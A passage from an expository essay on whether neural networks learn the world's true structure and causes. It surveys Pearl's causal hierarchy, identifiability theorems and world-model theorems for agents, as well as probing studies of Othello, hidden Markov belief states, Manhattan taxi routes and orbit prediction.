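The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for this kind of view in 1928, responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose someone says that the world contains three things, two of them close together and the third far from both. If "close" can stand for any relation, this is true of any three things. Given a spoon, a planet and a song, we can define a relation that holds between the spoon and the planet but not between either of them and the song. So we learn from the statement only that at least three things exist.

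The claim that a network shares its structure with the world has almost no content unless we specify which things and which relation we mean. Unpaired translation doesn't specify either, because it only links one network's vectors to another's.

Huh and colleagues can reply that they specify both. Each vector belongs to a particular input, such as a photograph of snow, and the relation is how much more often than chance two events occur together. With these fixed, the claim can be false. If snow became common on beaches, a kernel that still separated snow from beaches as strongly as before would be wrong. This answers Newman's objection, but the answer depends on the observation function. A network can directly measure only how often records occur together, and these frequencies match those of the events only if the records represent the events faithfully.

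### Reality or human practice?

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that networks are converging but denies that this reveals anything Platonic. Huh and colleagues' mathematics contains only relations between data points, and an ideal network learns a statistic of how data occur together. The paper bases its own interpretation on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the members of a category such as "game" have no feature common to all of them, only overlapping resemblances. On this reading, categories are useful summaries. Language and vision match because people use words and images together, within limits that the physical world imposes, and the shared structure reflects this practice at one point in time, though the practice keeps changing.

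Some of the evidence fits this reading well. Ramidi and Scharp's dragons have a stable place in texts and pictures only because people keep writing about them and drawing them. The reading also predicts that the shared structure will change when usage changes, as the neighbours of "tablet" presumably did when the word came to mean a computer.

The best reply to this interpretation appeals to the physical limits that the paper mentions. No convention could make snow common on hot beaches, and a simulated maze has walls whatever people call them. Where such limits are strict, a stable pattern of use also records how the world behaves. The interpretation is therefore more convincing for categories such as games than for the movement of objects.

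*Back into Plato's Cave* suggests another alternative to a single Platonic reality. It borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists of differences in warmth, and a bat's consists of echoes. Vision and language models might similarly have worlds that overlap only in part. This conflicts with the idea that every good model must end up with the same representation, but not with realism, since warmth and echoes are both real.

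### What is a representation about?

A network can be right about the world only if its representations are about the world, and Landau and Keren argue that similarity can't establish this. They use a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1987. Suppose a system enters a certain internal state whenever it receives a picture of a dog or a picture of a horse in poor light. We can say that it mistook the horse for a dog only if the state means "dog". But the state occurs just as reliably for "dog or horse in poor light", and if it means that, the system made no mistake. Two networks that respond to the same dogs and the same badly lit horses would agree perfectly in either case, so we couldn't use their agreement to determine which meaning is correct.

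According to teleosemantics, a family of theories, a state means whatever it has the function of indicating. A frog's brain state might be about flies because responding to flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. Networks have no such ancestors, but Landau and Keren cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from success and failure can also create functions. On this view, what a state means depends on how later parts of the system use it, so Landau and Keren recommend tracing how a network's components affect one another rather than only comparing kernels.

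One reply to this kind of objection appeals to training. If training penalises a classifier for calling horses dogs, that is a reason to say that the state has the function of indicating dogs. Li and colleagues also went beyond comparing kernels by joining the first half of one network to the second half of another, and the combined predictors planned successfully.

A language model, though, is trained to predict text. In the sheep example, training would reward a state that helped the model predict how often writers mention black sheep, regardless of how many are in the flock. If a state's function determines its meaning, that state is about what writers say, and we would need a further argument to show that the model also represents the flock.

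## Can the causes behind the data be recovered from observations alone?

Suppose a network has learned the exact joint distribution of events in the world, despite the ways records can distort it. The network may still not represent the causes of those events, because different causes can produce the same distribution.

A control panel has two lights, A and B. Light A is on half the time. Light B is on 80% of the time when A is on and 20% of the time when A is off.

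| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 40% | 10% |
| A off | 10% | 40% |

The table is symmetrical, so A is also on 80% of the time when B is on. These figures could arise if A switches B, B switches A, or a hidden timer switches both. A network with a KL divergence of zero makes the same predictions in all three cases. Its PMI kernel doesn't distinguish them either, since the PMI of a pair is the same in either order.

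The wirings give different results when someone intervenes, for example by attaching a battery to B so that it stays on.

| Wiring | A is on when we see B on | A is on when we force B on | B is on when we force A on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switches B | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| B switches A | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A timer switches both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Timing only partly reveals what causes what. If light A always comes on a moment before light B, then B can't be switching on A, but A may not be switching on B either, because a timer could be switching on both in turn.

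### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels.

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How likely is A to be on if we see B on? | P(A \| B) |
| Doing | How likely is A to be on if we force B on? | P(A \| do(B)) |
| Imagining | Both lights were off. Would A have been on if B had been on? | P(A with B on \| both off) |

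All three levels follow from a structural causal model. The model has one function for each variable, which calculates that variable's value from other variables and from background factors with known probabilities. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that each level determines those below it, because observing is the same as intervening on nothing.

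Answers at a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never determine the answers at a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves this as the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, there is another model that gives the same answers at one level but different answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

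Observations never fully determine what would happen if we intervened. If some variables in a model depend on others, we can build a second model that fits the same observations but in which one hidden factor produces all the dependence, as the timer does. If no variables depend on each other, we can add an effect that observation doesn't reveal. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a medical treatment. Half of all patients receive it, and half of each group recovers, treated or not. The treatment might do nothing, but the records would look the same if there were four equally common kinds of patient.

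| Kind of patient | Receives the treatment | Recovers without it | Recovers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The records don't show this because the only patients who would benefit never receive the treatment.

A randomised trial would show the benefit, but trials cannot answer some questions at the level of imagining. If half of the patients recover only with a treatment and the other half only without it, the recovery rate is 50% in both arms of a trial. A treatment that does nothing can give the same result. A patient who received the treatment and died would have survived without it in the first case, but would have died anyway in the second.

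We can still learn about causes from observations, but the theorem shows that we must add assumptions that the observations don't supply. Suppose the records include a timer, and we have a diagram of the panel in which the only connections run from the timer to the lights. The timer is on half the time. Light A is on about 89% of the time when the timer is on and 11% when it is off. B has no influence on A in the diagram, so forcing B on would leave A on 50% of the time. We can calculate this without touching the panel. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for such calculations. A network's inductive biases could supply the assumptions instead of a diagram, but we can't tell from the distribution alone whether they are right.

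### When the variables are hidden too

The panel's records at least list the lights. A photograph records only pixels, and the quantities that shaped them are latent. Suppose a collection of pictures shows a disc whose size s and brightness b vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution. A network that sees only the pictures might try to recover these two numbers. The trouble is that two other numbers would serve equally well:

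u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The variables u and v also follow independent standard normal distributions, and they determine every picture just as s and b do. But changing u alone changes both the size and the brightness of the disc.

For linear mixtures, in which each recorded number is a weighted sum of the sources, this ambiguity arises only with normal distributions. If the mixing can be nonlinear, the ambiguity always arises, because we can convert any continuous distribution into a normal one, rotate it and convert it back. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent sources mixed by an unknown nonlinear function have infinitely many such alternatives. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result that for any set of independent latent variables,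 another set produces exactly the same data, and each of its variables mixes all the originals. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help distinguish the two sets.

The switch from s and b to u and v doesn't conflict with the Platonic hypothesis, because it is a rotation with a reflection and preserves all inner products. Other alternatives change the kernel. Suppose we turn each point (s, b) around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, with no turn at distance 1 and a quarter turn at distance 2. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the new points have the same distribution as the originals. But the points (1, 0) and (2, 0), whose inner product is 2, become (1, 0) and (0, 2), whose inner product is 0. So without further assumptions, the data distribution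 doesn't even determine which scenes are similar in their latent variables.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovering the causes behind the data requires inductive biases or some form of supervision. They leave open the possibility of recovering them in practice, since real data may have structure that favours the true variables.

### What makes recovery possible

Time can provide such structure. Suppose the pictures are frames of a film. The disc's size has a correlation of 0.9 with its size one frame later, its brightness has a correlation of only 0.1 with its brightness one frame later, and neither helps predict the other. Then u in one frame has a correlation of 0.4 with v in the next, so u and v, unlike s and b, don't change independently. Hyvärinen and others have since proved that time structure can also rule out nonlinear alternatives, under further conditions.

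Auxiliary labels can also help recover the causes. If each picture is labeled with the month it was taken, and size and brightness vary differently from month to month, many of the false alternatives no longer fit the data. The proofs assume that the causes are independent within each month and that enough months differ in enough ways.

#### Paired views

Contrastive learning uses a third kind of extra information, namely which pictures belong together. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues prove in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) that this can be enough. Their main theorem assumes that:

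- each scene is a point z on a sphere, which may have many dimensions, and all points are equally likely;
- the function that turns scenes into pictures is one-to-one;
- a scene's partner in a positive pair is usually nearby, with a probability density proportional to e^(κ z·z′), where κ sets how close partners tend to be.

Since all scenes are equally common, PMI has a simple form in this world:

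PMI(z, z′) = κ z·z′ + constant

An ideal contrastive learner matches PMI up to a constant, so if its vectors have length 1 and its scale matches κ, its inner products equal those of the true scenes. Its representation is then a rotation or reflection of the true latent variables. Huh and colleagues linked the kernel only to how often events occur together, but here it also describes the latent variables that generated the pictures.

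The rotation remains unknown, so a single coordinate of the network may still mix size with brightness. Zimmermann and colleagues recover each variable separately, up to order, sign and scale, when they assume a different shape of latent space and a different rule for the pairs. They also report good recovery in experiments that clearly violated their assumptions. This is encouraging, but real datasets depart from these assumptions in many ways. For example, some scenes are far more common than others.

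#### Labels for classes

A classifier can recover latent variables without any pairs, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves. Here Patrik Reizinger and colleagues assume that each class has a typical direction v on the sphere and that its scenes cluster around this direction. The pictures must again be one-to-one with the scenes, and the classes' directions must differ in enough ways to cover every dimension. If the classes are equally common, a scene's log odds of belonging to class a rather than class b are

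κ z·(v_a − v_b)

A classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy must give the same odds. It calculates the log of these odds as f(x)·(w_a − w_b), where f(x) is its representation of the picture and w_a and w_b are its vectors for the two classes. f(x) and z must then be linearly related, by the argument Roeder and colleagues used for two networks with equal predictions.

The theorem recovers the scenes only up to an invertible linear map, so it doesn't determine the kernel. If the representations have length 1, as the scenes do, the map must be a rotation or reflection, so the kernel matches that of the scenes.

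Language models also minimise cross-entropy, with tokens as their classes. If text met the theorem's assumptions, the recovered variables would be those that determine the next token. These would include the writer's style and what the writer tends to mention, as well as the events the text describes.

#### Views that show only part of a scene

Records in different modalities rarely contain the same information. A silent film of a drummer may show the size of the drum, the force of each stroke and the colour of the room. A sound recording conveys the size, the force and the room's echo. Imant Daunhawer and colleagues proved in 2023 that contrastive learning on such pairs can recover the shared variables, here size and force, as a block. The network's representation then contains size and force but not colour or echo, though an invertible function may have mixed size and force together.

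Dingling Yao and colleagues extended this to more than two views in 2024. A third record that measures only the force, such as readings from a sensor on the drumstick, lets a learner separate force from size. Their theorem also allows the latent variables to cause one another.

These results fit Huh and colleagues' conjecture that agreement is limited by the information that records share. But an arbitrary invertible function can distort the shared block, so two networks could both recover the size and the force and still have different kernels.

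#### From variables to causes

Recovering the latent variables is only part of the task. A network that inferred from photographs of the panel exactly when each light was on would still have to determine how the lights were wired.

Interventions can provide the missing information. If we have a second set of photographs from a period when someone held B on, and A was on 50% of the time, then B doesn't switch A. Interventions can also help identify the variables themselves. An intervention on one variable leaves the mechanisms behind the others unchanged, whereas in a false model that mixes the variables, several mechanisms would seem to change at once. Theorems in this field, called causal representation learning, typically require data from at least one intervention on every latent variable. Few ordinary collections of text or images include a record of such interventions.

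### What a robust agent must know

Another approach is to use what a system can do to infer what it has learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under enough changes to that environment.

The panel shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent has to guess whether light A is on, without seeing it, and earns a point for a correct guess. We tell the agent that someone is holding B on, and that with probability q the same person has also forced A off. If A is on with probability p when only B is forced, it is now on with probability (1 − q)p. The best guess changes from "on" to "off" when this equals one half, which happens at

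q = 1 − 1/(2p)

If B switches A, then p is 0.8, and the agent should change its guess when q reaches 37.5%. With either of the other wirings, p is 0.5, and the agent should guess "off" as soon as q is above zero. We can calculate p by varying q and seeing when the guess changes, even though the agent never states a probability.

Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this kind reveal the whole causal graph and joint distribution of all variables that influence the agent's score, which may include variables the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstructed probabilities have errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can find good decisions under such changes.

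The proof needs strong assumptions:

- the agent's decision has no effect on the variables that determine its score, as when a doctor classifies a patient's risk without treating the patient;
- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves;
- the agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions, meaning changes to single variables that ignore the values of the others, and these must cover every variable, including hidden common causes;
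- the environment isn't one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable has no effect on the average score.

Richens and Everitt restrict the agent's decision mainly to simplify the proof, which they expect would still work without the restriction. They also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that adapts without this information must know at least as much as one that has it.

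The result doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's good decisions under interventions already contain information about the effects of interventions. The proof shows that an agent with this competence must have causal knowledge, but not how it could acquire the competence. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, and so no agent can be reliably robust. The result shows what robustness would require of large models, but low loss on the training distribution doesn't establish that a model is robust.

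### Agents that pursue goals

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover agents that change their environment, such as robots. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Here a world model means the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stiff door succeeds 70% of the time. The robot must make 50 attempts, and before starting it turns left to aim for at most k successes or right to aim for more than k. A good agent turns right for every k up to 34 and left from 35 onwards, since 35 is the typical number of successes. We can therefore infer from its choices that the door opens about 35 times in 50.

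Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. If, for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

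√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. With 10,001 steps, these limits are ten times smaller. But for a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at 101 steps is 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so a capable agent may know very little about rare events.

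An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have a world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely each one is. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action.

An experiment also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The agents' choices still revealed the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

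#### Objections and extensions

Real agents often act at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. The extended theorem requires δ to be below one half for agents that act at random. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) obtains a similar extension if the environment can return to its starting point, but it recovers a model of the agent's observations, not of the hidden state.

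*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well on average rather than succeed on every goal. Suppose one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. The agent's loss, relative to the best possible success rate, is two-thirds of the probability that it picks the worse option, so a 2% loss means it picks wrongly 3% of the time. Low average losses therefore still limit how wrong the agent's implied model can be. But the part of Nayebi's error bound that comes from these losses doesn't shrink as goals get longer, whereas the bound in the 2025 theorem falls towards zero.

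When the agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden processes can look the same to it. Nayebi proves that its memory must then separate histories that call for clearly different predictions, but not that it must represent the hidden process itself. More directly relevant to the Platonic hypothesis, he also proves that any two nearly perfect agents must draw the same distinctions between situations, under further assumptions, including that neither stores more than it needs. The agents may encode these distinctions in any invertible way, so their kernels can differ. They also need not draw distinctions that their tasks never test.

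The model that such an agent must contain reaches the level of doing, because the agent chooses its actions and the transition probabilities describe their results. Nayebi proves that these probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The probabilities also leave open how variables affect one another at a given moment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can plan perfectly from the transition probabilities without knowing whether one part of the state causes another. It could know how every button changes the panel and still not know whether light A switches light B, unless some button acts on one light alone.

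Under the 2025 theorem, an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could calculate one from its choices. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has a separate internal model or uses one to plan. It applies to any architecture, so it would cover a large language model acting as an agent that met the theorem's conditions. A model that only predicts text doesn't pursue goals in the world the text describes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has learned anything about that world.

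### Learning from other people's experiments

Texts describe what people did and what happened next, as well as what people saw. Suppose A turns B on, and a collection of texts contains 1,000 observations of B being on, with A also on in 800 of them. The texts also report 100 experiments in which someone forced B on, and A was on in 50 of those. A network that treated both kinds of report alike would predict a 77% chance that A was on (850 out of 1,100). A network that separates them can predict 80% for the observations and 50% for the experiments, which gives it a lower loss. Training to predict text therefore rewards learning what interventions do, when the texts report them.

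This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the texts record how B came to be on as well as the states of the two lights. But the 50% measures the effect of forcing B on only if the experimenters' choice was unrelated to the timer or any other hidden cause. A report that they tossed a coin to decide when to force B on would support this assumption.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a system can learn how to experiment without running experiments during training. Similarly, a person who has read many accounts of engineers changing one part at a time can apply the same strategy to an unfamiliar machine. The paper finds that systems trained only on recorded data can learn such strategies and use them when they are later allowed to act, particularly if the data include explanations. It still predicts that systems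 with active training will develop more robust strategies. It is an open question whether passive learning works in practice without the paper's simplifying assumptions.

A passive learner also depends on which experiments people choose to run and report. Suppose 100 laboratories test a useless drug, and 5 of them find an effect by chance. If all 5 publish, but only 10 of the other 95 do, a third of the published reports describe an effect. A network that matches the texts perfectly will reproduce this proportion, just as it will make sheep black in 61% of the cases where it names their colour. It could correct for the bias only if other texts included evidence of how often laboratories leave null results unpublished.

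The texts may still contain enough theory to predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried, as they do for many questions in physics. Where they don't, several causal models may fit every report, and a network that can't run the experiment has no data to choose between them.

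## When the true process is known, do networks learn it?

Nobody knows the joint distribution of the events behind web text or photographs, so nobody can check directly whether a network has learned it. In an artificial world, the experimenter writes the rules, so they know the world's state at each moment, what can happen next and how likely it is. They can check whether a network has learned each of these, and can also test it in situations that never occur in its training data.

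The records can also be complete. In a board game, for example, the list of moves determines the position of every piece. If a network fails to learn such a game, a faulty observation function can't be the reason.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change many squares.

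Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind the GPT models, to continue lists of Othello moves. The network received only an arbitrary token for each square, such as C5 or D6. Its input did not specify that there was a board, which squares were neighbours or that discs changed colour. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

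Before training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 93% of the time. This fell to 0.01% after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training games.

They then trained probes to read from the network's representation whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers.

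| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 50% of the time, so even a network with random weights preserves some information about the board. The difference between the rows is the evidence that training produced a representation of the board.

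The linear probes did badly because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, and that a linear probe can read this. Black discs belong to the current player on odd moves and to the opponent on even ones, so colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute. When the target is ownership, linear probes succeed even on a single-layer network, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

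#### Editing the board

A network might contain information about the board without using it. To check, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's vector until the probe read one square differently, such as black instead of white, then let the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers draw on earlier vectors that still contain the original board. If the network uses the board to choose moves, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board.

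In 1,000 test cases, the moves predicted after the edit contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second set is stronger evidence because no list of moves in the training data could have led to those boards.

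Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, on Othello games. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that these features could be linked to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The networks agree with one another and with a world that the experimenters know, but all seven learned from the same kind of game records.

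### An ideal observer's probabilities

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but records usually leave the state of the world uncertain, and the best a predictor can do is give each possible state a probability. Suppose a hidden switch is either up or down, and a lamp flashes red or green once a minute. The flash is red 80% of the time when the switch is up and 20% of the time when it is down. After each flash, the switch has a 10% chance of changing position.

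Before the first flash, an observer thinks there is a 50% probability that the switch is up. A red flash raises this to 80%. But the switch may have moved since, so the probability that it is up now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

| Flashes so far | Probability that the switch is up | Probability that the next flash is red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Red | 74% | 64% |
| Red, red | 84% | 70% |
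| Red, green | 43% | 46% |

In general, let η be a row of the observer's probabilities for the hidden states. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i produces x and then changes to state j. After the observer sees x, the new probabilities are

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a red flash, the rows of the matrix are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the total gives (0.74, 0.26).

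The row η is called a belief state. A network that had learned how the switch and the lamp work, but didn't track where the switch probably was, would predict poorly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore expected transformers to represent belief states as well as the rules of the process. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they tested this on hidden Markov processes, which work like the switch and the lamp. The hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and produces a token each time.

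Shai and colleagues first used a process with three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer on the tokens alone and fitted a linear map from its 64-number vectors to the correct belief states. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal.

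A flexible enough map might produce a pattern from anything, so they ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared for the 80% of inputs left out of the fitting. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, the map sent every vector to the middle of the triangle.

#### More than the next token

Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token and different predictions for later ones. Suppose a process repeats 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. After seeing 1 and then 0, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that has a 75% chance of being 1, whereas in the first case it is always 0.

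Shai and colleagues' second process has many such pairs. It repeatedly generates two random bits and then their exclusive-or, a relationship that a table of pairs can't capture. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states. Distances between these states in the network's representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So a network trained only to predict the next token also represented information relevant to later tokens.

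This result required the vectors from all the layers together. The final layer alone didn't preserve the belief states, because by then the network can discard distinctions that don't affect its prediction of the next token. The finding also shows only that a linear map can recover the belief states, which doesn't determine the kernel.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it isn't peculiar to transformers. Different architectures might agree on it because the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief state, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains. The belief state therefore contains everything about the past that is useful for prediction.

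Tracking a complicated world this way could take an enormous number of dimensions. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 joint positions, so a belief about all of them at once can take 1,023 numbers. If the switches are independent, ten numbers are enough, one for each. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that transformers represent independent processes separately, and finds that they also do this for processes that influence each other. It also reports that replacing the network's belief about one process with a different one steered that belief separately from the others, so the network uses the information that the linear map reads.

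### Can a network give good directions without a good map?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southeast". The true world was a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with disturbances that imitate traffic, and random walks.

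All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. But legal next moves can be weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program could pick columns at random, without using any information about the board, and its moves would be legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

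Vafa and colleagues therefore examined longer continuations, with two tests:

- Compression: two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. Any continuation that the network accepts after one route, it should also accept after the other.
- Distinction: two routes lead to different places. The network should accept the continuations that are legal from one place but not from the other.

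A network accepts a continuation if it gives each turn in the continuation a probability above 1%. In the compression test, the researchers drew 30 continuations after the first route and counted a failure if the network rejected any of them after the second route. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
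|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Even the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from 6,400 of its routes, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To rule out the possibility that the network had a good map but made occasional mistakes, they drew another map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan's actual street map.

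#### A faithful map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the network's vectors over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for each intersection. For nearly every intersection, the direction closest to a new vector was the correct one at least 90% of the time.

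They then edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its real position and added the direction for another intersection, also one turn from the destination but on a different side. In 93% of 200 cases, the network produced the turn that was correct from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and adding a random intersection's direction instead produced that turn 8% of the time.

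The network also represented the streets. The researchers added the direction for an intersection and gave the network a turn. For 77% of the streets they tested, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. A separate part of the representation pointed to the destination, like a compass. When the researchers removed this part, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

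Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents over 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly in a 244-dimensional space, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger, and a turn that is legal there may be illegal at the taxi's true position. The signal was weakest when a taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in training met these conditions, compared with 5.4% in the rides used to make the strange map.

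In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers examined, the network located both taxis at the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures came later, during long and unusual continuations. But when the researchers strengthened the network's representation of the correct position after every turn, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success under detours from 63% to 72%. Losing track of the taxi's position therefore explains part of the network's failure, but perhaps not all of it.

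The two studies are largely compatible, because Vafa and colleagues define a world model by the sequences a network accepts, while Beckmann and colleagues look for a map the network uses. A network could meet the second standard but fail the first, like someone who has an accurate map but keeps losing their place. The defence also covers only the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections in the network trained on plain shortest paths, and 17% in the one trained on shortest paths with traffic.

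### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

An inductive bias probe tests whether a network has learned a certain world model. Researchers train the network briefly on many small new tasks and examine how it generalises. If it has learned the world model, its inductive bias should favour patterns that depend on the states of that model.

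In a simple version of the test, which uses Othello, the researchers label every possible board 0 or 1 at random and train the network further on a few games with their labels. One score measures whether the network then gives the same label to games that reach the same board. A second measures whether it tends to treat different boards differently. Both scores are 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an uninformative one.

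A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same transformer without any earlier training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made it more inclined to generalise by board. A network can use the board to find legal moves and still rely on other cues when it learns a new task, so this result need not contradict the experiments in which editing the board changed the predicted moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks tend to group boards with the same legal moves. When they trained networks to reconstruct the full board, the results were often wrong but frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards.

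For the orbits, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas they found were nonsensical and differed between five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A learner given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

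The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other learner was given the masses that the force depends on, while the transformer had only a record of positions. Those positions reveal little about the masses, since a heavier planet is pulled proportionally harder and so follows nearly the same path as a lighter one would. However, the missing masses don't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

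#### Kepler or Newton?

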